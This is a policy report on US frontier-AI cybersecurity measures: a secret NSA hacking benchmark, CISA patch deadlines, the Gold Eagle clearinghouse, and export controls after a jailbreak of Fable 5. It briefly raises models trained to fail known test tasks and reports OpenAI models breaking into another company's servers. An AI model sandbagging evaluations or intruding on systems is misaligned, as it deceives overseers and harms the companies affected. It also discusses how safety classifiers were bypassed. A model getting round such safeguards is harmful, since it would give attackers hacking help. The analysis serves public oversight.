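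These methods could overlap with the classified benchmark, since NSA has a part in both, but neither document connects them. The science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director review the standard methods before any publication. The memorandum's 15 addressees don't include the Secretary of Commerce.

The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." An agency could therefore keep testing a company's models after deciding not to rely on them. This is sensible because attackers may still use a model that the government won't buy.

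The memorandum also calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". NSA therefore wants early access both to use the models in its own work and to judge how dangerous they are. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". As Defense One notes, "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running it inside a government system or testing it against classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given NSA an unreleased model.

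Defense One also cites a New York Times report on NSA's use of Mythos, which had been unclear in April. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA therefore has reason to want models that score high on the benchmark, which matters in the debate over which agency should lead.

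### What is known of the unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials said they were talking to many more companies but wouldn't say what the framework contained. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged this but said officials weren't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

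The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Meta and Google as taking part in the process. The government has not published a list of participants, and a company that attended a briefing has not necessarily agreed to submit a model.

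Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the final document, Axios reported in September, so some companies are working from memory. Most public information about it comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

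It is unclear how this definition fits with the classified threshold. Under the order, coverage depends on hacking ability, which a test can at least estimate. The reported definition adds a condition about how the company releases the model and is otherwise vaguer. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that it amounts to the government telling companies, "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. A company could apply that standard fairly easily to its flagship model, but it would be much harder to apply to a smaller model with unusually good hacking skills.

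The framework's largest gap is its exclusion of open models. Section 3 of the order refers to "AI models" without excepting those whose weights are public, but the framework reportedly leaves them out and disclaims any restriction on them after release. The reason is political, as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants American open-source AI to be a top choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). For security, though, testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them. The framework would not cover an American company that planned to publish an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, even though it would cover a competitor with an equally capable closed model. By August 5, the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according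 to the headline of an article in The Daily Signal (2026).

In September, people familiar with the framework told Axios that it still left basic questions open, such as how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. They also said it had no process for reporting incidents to the public, a gap that became more conspicuous after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July.

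On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over government power, asked four agencies for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. It sued on September 1. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argues that the information loses value within weeks because each new model may go through the process before anyone outside can examine the rules. The group had received 132 pages by mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but at the start of November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to produce key documents despite it.

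### Reasons for keeping the standard secret

The administration has said little in public to justify the secrecy. The Daily Signal reports two defenses of keeping the framework private: national security and the fact that it is still changing. The second defense is weak because agencies often publish drafts and revise them. In November, Commerce's own testing center asked for public comments on its draft guidance for uplift tests.

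National security is a much better reason for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret. A useful test of attacks on government systems might imitate a classified network, and publishing it would show foreign intelligence services that network's layout and weaknesses. Even a list of the skills NSA tests could reveal which kinds of attack it fears most, or which ones it uses.

Published tasks also lose their value as tests because developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident. A company that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could instead train its model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of training harder.

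Secrecy is less useful for hiding how capable American models are. AISI publishes descriptions of its ranges, as well as success rates and costs, including for American models, and CAISI has published its own comparisons. Anyone can also run a released model on public benchmarks. A foreign government can therefore already find out roughly how well a leading American model hacks. It can't easily learn how an unreleased model performs against American defenses, which is the information most worth protecting.

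### Reasons for publishing it

Companies have trouble planning for a threshold they don't know. Suppose a developer's model finishes a simulated attack in 50 of 100 runs. If the government had published a threshold of 70% on a comparable range, those runs would be enough to show that the model was below it. With a secret threshold, the developer could measure the model's ability almost exactly with a million runs and still not know whether the model was covered. The developer can ask the government, but only once it has something to test, and by then it may have promised customers a release date.

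In a letter to six senior officials on August 3, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff and three Democratic colleagues (2026) argued that this uncertainty also affects customers, because a hospital or an allied government that can't predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one. Their main examples were the June export controls and the limited release of an OpenAI model, rather than the benchmark. A 30-day review before release is also much less disruptive than losing a model already in use. Their argument applies more strongly to the unpublished rules for restricting models than to the secret test items.

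Smaller developers have a further disadvantage. Companies that officials didn't brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Many smaller companies may never build a model that reaches the threshold, but those that could reach it need to know what review would involve while they are still deciding what to build and how to release it.

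Outsiders also can't check a classified test for mistakes, and tests of hacking ability often contain them. Readers know about Irregular's misjudged difficulty labels and the setup error on AISI's hardest range because the evaluators published enough to reveal them. NSA's testers may be just as careful, but a similar error in their benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without its developer finding out why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith".

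Unpublished rules also make favoritism hard to detect. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and the public can't see who gets it or why. The sources cited here contain no evidence that officials have chosen partners improperly, but if officials did so, a competitor that lost out would have little way to show it.

### Public criteria and secret test items

Many of the critics aren't asking the government to publish the test itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there "may be good reasons" to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Protect Democracy isn't seeking the benchmark or the threshold in its lawsuit, and the 28 groups accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework. The administration could therefore meet most of these demands without declassifying anything.

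It could also publish the criteria while keeping the tasks secret. A public criterion might cover any model that can take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, without human help, in at least half of its runs. The criterion would also have to specify the test conditions, such as the defenses and the token budget. The NSA would then test models against it on networks that developers had never seen.

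A developer could build or rent a similar range to estimate where its model stood, but the estimate would be rough because two ranges that fit the same description can differ greatly in difficulty. NSA could make such estimates more useful by publishing how a few older models scored on the classified benchmark. If developers knew that one well-known model was just below the threshold and another was above it, they could compare their own models with both on public tests. Publishing these scores would reveal little to an adversary, who could test the older models too.

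Keeping the tasks secret would still take care. When CAISI tests American models through cloud services, it sends its tasks to computers that the developers control, and a developer could in principle record them. NSA can't send classified tasks that way, so it would need to run the model inside a secure government system. This may be one reason for the framework's reported rules on storage and access logs. The developer would then have to either trust the government with its weights, which are its most valuable asset, or install the model in a sealed environment that neither side fully controls.

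Someone outside NSA would also have to check that the secret tasks matched the public criteria. Experts with security clearances could do this without publishing what they saw. The five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and under what legal authority. They also asked how an affected company could present technical evidence and appeal. The government could allow both outside review and appeals without revealing any test items.

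A secret threshold is easier for the government to raise than a published one when the test goes out of date. NSA's benchmark will probably saturate quickly, as AISI's hardest range did. Once every leading model is over the threshold, being "covered" no longer separates the most dangerous models from the rest, and officials will want to raise it. If the threshold were public, they would have to explain why a level of hacking ability that worried them one year is acceptable the next.

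## The vulnerability clearinghouse and CISA's directives

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 aims to use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and to get the fixes installed. It gave most of the agencies involved 30 days, until July 2, 2026. Homeland Security, acting through CISA, was to issue directives and guidance for civilian networks. Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the release of patches. The White House budget office was to determine whether existing grant programs had money for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

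CISA issued a directive on June 10. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The order also directed CISA to help get security tools to state and local governments and to infrastructure operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, these tools were to include covered frontier models, those above NSA's classified threshold. Neither the June directive nor the Gold Eagle announcement gives small operators access to such a model.

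### Deadlines for patching federal systems

The notice from CISA (2026) says that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 therefore tells civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and lets them put off the rest. An agency sets its deadline for each flaw by answering four questions:

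- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

Deadlines range from three to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. When a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. For these cases, CISA's guidance suggests that staff identify the affected systems within two hours of the flaw's entry in the catalog. It suggests that they use the first day to save evidence and then install the patch, in that order because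 a computer loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, and that they finish a report on any intrusion by the end of the third day.

A flaw that a model has just found won't be in the catalog unless attackers found it too, so an agency may start with a longer deadline to fix it, which shortens after the first known attack. This is a sensible way to ration limited staff time, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

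CISA found that only 1% of one large agency's vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA had already set a similarly tight deadline by October 27, giving agencies until that Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

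Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the directive's deadlines, so it is too early to judge whether Beardsley is right. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory by the same date. Other contractors must follow the directive only if their contracts require it. Private companies don't have to follow it, though CISA encourages them to.

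### What Gold Eagle does

Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. A senior White House official said the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle also accepts reports from outsiders through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's coordination center, CERT/CC, has long connected people who find flaws with those who can fix them.

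According to an institute employee cited in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), VINCE takes in a large volume of reports, uses automation and AI to analyze and rank them, and passes them to CERT/CC, which may then contact the software's makers. In an August 14 fact sheet, CISA described Gold Eagle as software for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. That description is narrower than the executive order, which also assigned the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and patch distribution.

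Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or how the clearinghouse would work with CISA's existing programs.

In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but it didn't say how many or name the companies involved. It also said the project used "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that it came with little or no new money. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure expert who runs the consulting firm Luta Security, urged the government to measure how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, before and after the program starts. She points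 out that without a baseline, nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped.

### A flaw's path from discovery to installation

Suppose a bank's security team runs a frontier model overnight on an open-source library that reads image files. The model finds a flaw and produces a file that crashes the library. A hospital's X-ray viewer, the bank's document system and several phone apps include this library.

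Someone first has to confirm that the flaw is real, that an attacker could reach it in normal use and that nobody has already reported it. People disagree about how much this validation still slows the process. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated" because companies have become much better at sorting real flaws from false ones. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that validation is still largely human work, even at Anthropic. Both could be right if models now filter out most bad reports but people still have to check the rest.

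The bank can then write directly to the library's maintainers, as most people who find flaws do, or report through VINCE. A report to VINCE may have to wait for an analyst. Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have the money to hire enough analysts for a program this large, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could go unreviewed for weeks or months.

The maintainers, who may be two volunteers, have to understand the flaw and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. If they receive 20 valid reports a week and can fix five, their backlog grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks it contains 150 flaws, or 30 weeks of work. Finding flaws faster makes the backlog longer, though a good ranking would help the maintainers fix the worst ones first.

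Even after the library is patched, the company that makes the X-ray viewer still has to realize that its product contains the library, then build and test a new version. Few companies document which open-source code they use. After attackers exploited a flaw in the logging library Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing affected software.

The hospital still has to install the new version. Before it does, an attacker can compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw, and AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within minutes. Organizations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalog, according to a Verizon report that CISA officials cited. They fully fixed only 26% of those flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The catalog contains only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so organizations are unlikely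 to fix other flaws any faster.

If validating the bank's flaw took seven days, developing a patch took 30 and installing it took 43, the total would be 80 days. A clearinghouse that cut validation to one day would reduce the total to 74. Halving the installation time would reduce it to about 58 and shorten the period when attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. The experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive thought Gold Eagle was most promising as a way to tell people about patches and help them decide which to install first. They were more skeptical about its scanning and validation.

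Installing patches quickly isn't enough when attackers find the flaw first. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that exploits appeared an average of seven days before the patch. Some industrial equipment can't be patched, so its operators have to protect it in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

### How many flaws AI finds and how many get fixed

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

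Many of the flaws were probably there all along, so the increase doesn't show that software became twice as dangerous. Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4%, but because the total more than doubled, the number exploited must have roughly doubled too, to about 1,400. That figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may still exploit recently recorded flaws.

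Defenders can't know in advance which 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws attackers will use, so they have to guess which to fix first, and the best guess depends on the network. Moussouris argues that two or three of the four criteria in CISA's directive give different results in different organizations, so a central clearinghouse can't produce one list of priorities that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Gold Eagle could still tell all of them which flaws attackers have started to use, since that information is the same for every organization.

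Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. A rich company with paid engineers can evidently fix flaws roughly as fast as AI finds them, at least for a month. Microsoft also combines many fixes into each update, so its customers don't have to install 1,400 patches separately. But the count doesn't show how many customers installed the updates.

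Open-source projects are having more trouble. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, mostly in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). When Gold Eagle launched in July, Moussouris had counted 97 patched bugs out of nearly 1,600 valid reports, or about 6%. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 120 flaws while nearly 3,500 new reports arrived.

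The 4% understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were probably recent. Moussouris found that part of Anthropic's dashboard had not changed since May 22, so the ledger may also be missing some patches. The figures don't measure the severity of the remaining flaws either, and 4,866 minor bugs would matter less than one that let attackers take over a widely used server. Even so, the backlog is so large that slow record-keeping probably doesn't explain most of it.

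### Objections to the clearinghouse

A central collection of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals. Moussouris asks why anyone would attack a thousand organizations "when you can hit one bug jackpot". The government's record partly supports her concern, since the keys to some of CISA's cloud systems were exposed in a public code repository for six months. More recently, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that banking regulators had assured House lawmakers that they were "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system. That breach doesn't necessarily affect Gold Eagle, which receives outside reports through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

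CERT/CC was handling reports of unpatched flaws long before Gold Eagle, so the risk isn't new, though it grows with the number of reports. Lorenc also expects most people to keep reporting to software makers first, which would leave only a small part of the world's unpatched flaws in VINCE. A theft would then be less damaging, but the clearinghouse would also be less useful. Faster patching would reduce the risk without this drawback. If 100 flaws arrive each week and each takes ten weeks to patch, the clearinghouse holds about 1,000 unpatched flaws at any time. Patching them in five weeks would halve that number.

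Companies also worry about the legal consequences of sharing what they find. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that giving Gold Eagle information about vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The danger is probably greatest when a bank reports a weakness in its own systems rather than a flaw in another company's software, because a plaintiff could later use the report to show that the bank knew about the problem.

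The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about threats. When Gold Eagle launched, the act's core protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Shane Barney, a former security chief at the federal immigration services agency, wants Congress to strengthen the protections. A clearinghouse would be most useful for reports of flaws that have no fix yet, but Barney told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may be especially reluctant to report them (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

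Treasury's lead role also raises doubts. Moussouris says the department lacks experience in coordinating vulnerabilities and the relationships with researchers and software makers that CERT/CC and CISA have built over decades. However, large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so Treasury was already close to some of its most experienced users, and CERT/CC and CISA still do much of the technical work. Treasury's inexperience therefore seems more likely to affect whose problems get attention than how well individual reports are handled. K&L Gates saw signs of an early emphasis on financial institutions, to which a flaw in water-treatment equipment may matter little.

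Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the government doesn't need a new clearinghouse. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat have all recently started their own programs to coordinate or fix flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) also describes state initiatives. Some duplication is likely, but the private programs can't replace everything the government could contribute. Intelligence agencies may know which flaws a foreign government is preparing to use, and a private program would learn this only if the agencies shared it. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the private programs, called telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it "a really important role for the government."

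### Attackers, defenders and small operators

In its November 2026 assessment, GAO found that AI helps both attackers and defenders but did not say which it helps more. Attackers use it to write more convincing phishing messages and, increasingly, to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one case from June, attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them against commercial security products and reported what worked. Defenders use AI to analyze network traffic and find flaws in source code.

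Software makers have some lasting advantages because they have the source code and can scan it before they release a product. If they did this thoroughly, attackers' models would eventually have fewer flaws to find. But attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to wait for a patch and then install it. AI may therefore favor attackers for now, particularly against organizations that are slow to patch, even if it favors defenders later.

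Several of the obstacles GAO lists for defenders have little to do with how good the models are. They include cost, a shortage of staff with AI skills, difficulty connecting new tools to old systems and too little data sharing. GAO presents 16 policy options without recommending any. One is to improve the sharing of threat information, which is also Gold Eagle's purpose. Another is to require a person's approval before an AI tool takes a consequential security action. This could prevent an automated mistake from shutting down a hospital's network, but the hospital would need someone available at all hours to approve such actions.

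Cost and lack of staff are hardest on the small operators named in the executive order. A rural hospital with one or two computer technicians could use a frontier model to look for badly configured machines on its network. It couldn't do much about flaws in its X-ray software, because only the manufacturer can fix those. It would probably benefit more from quick patches and help installing them than from access to the model. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects Gold Eagle to "level the playing field" for local governments and other small operators by sharing what AI finds.

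That help would have to reach thousands of organizations that Treasury has never worked with. CISA has the most experience advising them, though it has lost staff and put many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators on hold. The White House also left CISA out of its new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

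## The export controls on Anthropic's models and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. While the controls were in place, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

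### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to Project Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like dangerous hacking. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

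On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to give cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had some reason not to exaggerate the problem.

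Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then held calls with officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly true, because Amodei argued that the problem was minor, and officials who thought it was serious could have taken that as a refusal.

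Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic could export either model anywhere or provide it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

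Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group already had access to Mythos, but it was unclear what they based this on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this concern with the company.

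### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, members of the public could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. With Amazon's technique, Fable 5 identified software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. At least eight other models could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Kimi K2.7 is an open Chinese model, so shutting down Fable 5 could not have denied China the ability to find these flaws.

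Part of the disagreement may come from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers only on requests within the margin has bypassed the safeguards but gained little. Amazon could therefore have bypassed the safeguards, as officials said, without obtaining anything dangerous, as Anthropic said.

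Anthropic's comparison shows that nobody needed Fable 5 to produce the examples in Amazon's report, but not what the same technique would have produced against a harder target, such as a fully patched browser, where Mythos-class models have a larger advantage. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to those models, but it ran the tests itself and had an interest in getting its product restored. Still, it named the models it tested and said what they could do, while the government published no technical evidence, so on the public record Anthropic has the better case about Amazon's examples.

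Security leaders supported Anthropic's position in an open letter organized by Corridor's Alex Stamos. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak only let people review code for security problems. The letter had 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current or former security chiefs, when SC Media covered it in *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

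Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the export controls, accused some of the letter's signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security startup, thought the letter contradicted itself. It has at least some tension, because if other models are about as good, defenders lose little from losing access to Fable 5. But Fable 5 could have been noticeably better at routine defensive work without giving attackers anything new.

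Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason has little to do with Amazon's examples. If officials mainly wanted time to fix their own networks, a narrow jailbreak could have worried them simply by casting doubt on the safeguards. That motive would also explain why they treated the shutdown as temporary.

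### How Commerce lifted the controls

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense because officials knew who would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing misuse depended on that model's safeguards. Officials had also worried about some of the earlier Mythos partners. Semafor reported concern that one of them, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

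Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, and the system passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's other claim, that any remaining answers contain too little detail to help an attacker, is therefore at least as important as the 99% figure.

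Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report any it found, to disclose malicious use of its models, and to cooperate with officials on procedures for releasing both its existing models and later ones. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these obligations or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) refers to these terms.

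Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It said it would provide staff to work with them and a "significant" amount of computing power, and take part in the new vulnerability clearinghouse. After the license requirement ended, the company was still coordinating with the government before restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

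To make the next dispute easier to settle, Anthropic proposed a common way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would get a score on each of four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain the technique?

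The dispute in June was over the first two questions. Anthropic said the bypass added nothing and worked only narrowly, while officials said it opened up everything. Testers could have checked these claims by trying the bypass on a range of hacking tasks and running weaker models on the same tasks. The proposal doesn't specify what score would justify government action, but with it both sides would at least have known what to test.

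### What counts as an export

Commerce's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS, the department's export office, applies the act through regulations. In the simplest case, an *export* means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. The item can be a machine, software, or technical information.

A *deemed export* is a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

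Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had been as broad as the one to Anthropic, which covered every foreign person in the world.

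How well the law fits depends on what the foreign person receives. If Anthropic gives an Indian engineer on a work visa access to Fable 5's weights at its San Francisco office, it is probably releasing technology, and therefore making a deemed export to India, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law.

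If a French student in Boston asks Fable 5 a question, the student gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology itself. The deemed export rule also leaves out *object code*, the version of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

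The deemed export rule doesn't apply to a bank in Toronto that uses Fable 5 over the internet, because the bank is outside the United States. The model stays on its server, and only the bank's questions and the model's answers cross the border. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that its regulations don't cover.

Commerce has two plausible replies. One is that foreign users could distill the model by training their own on its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay argues that sharing object code doesn't count as a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, so giving access to a model shouldn't count as one just because someone could distill it. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because someone can copy much of a model's ability without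 reconstructing its weights.

The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop something the regulations cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument might apply to a detailed exploit but not to help with a student's French essay, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such access.

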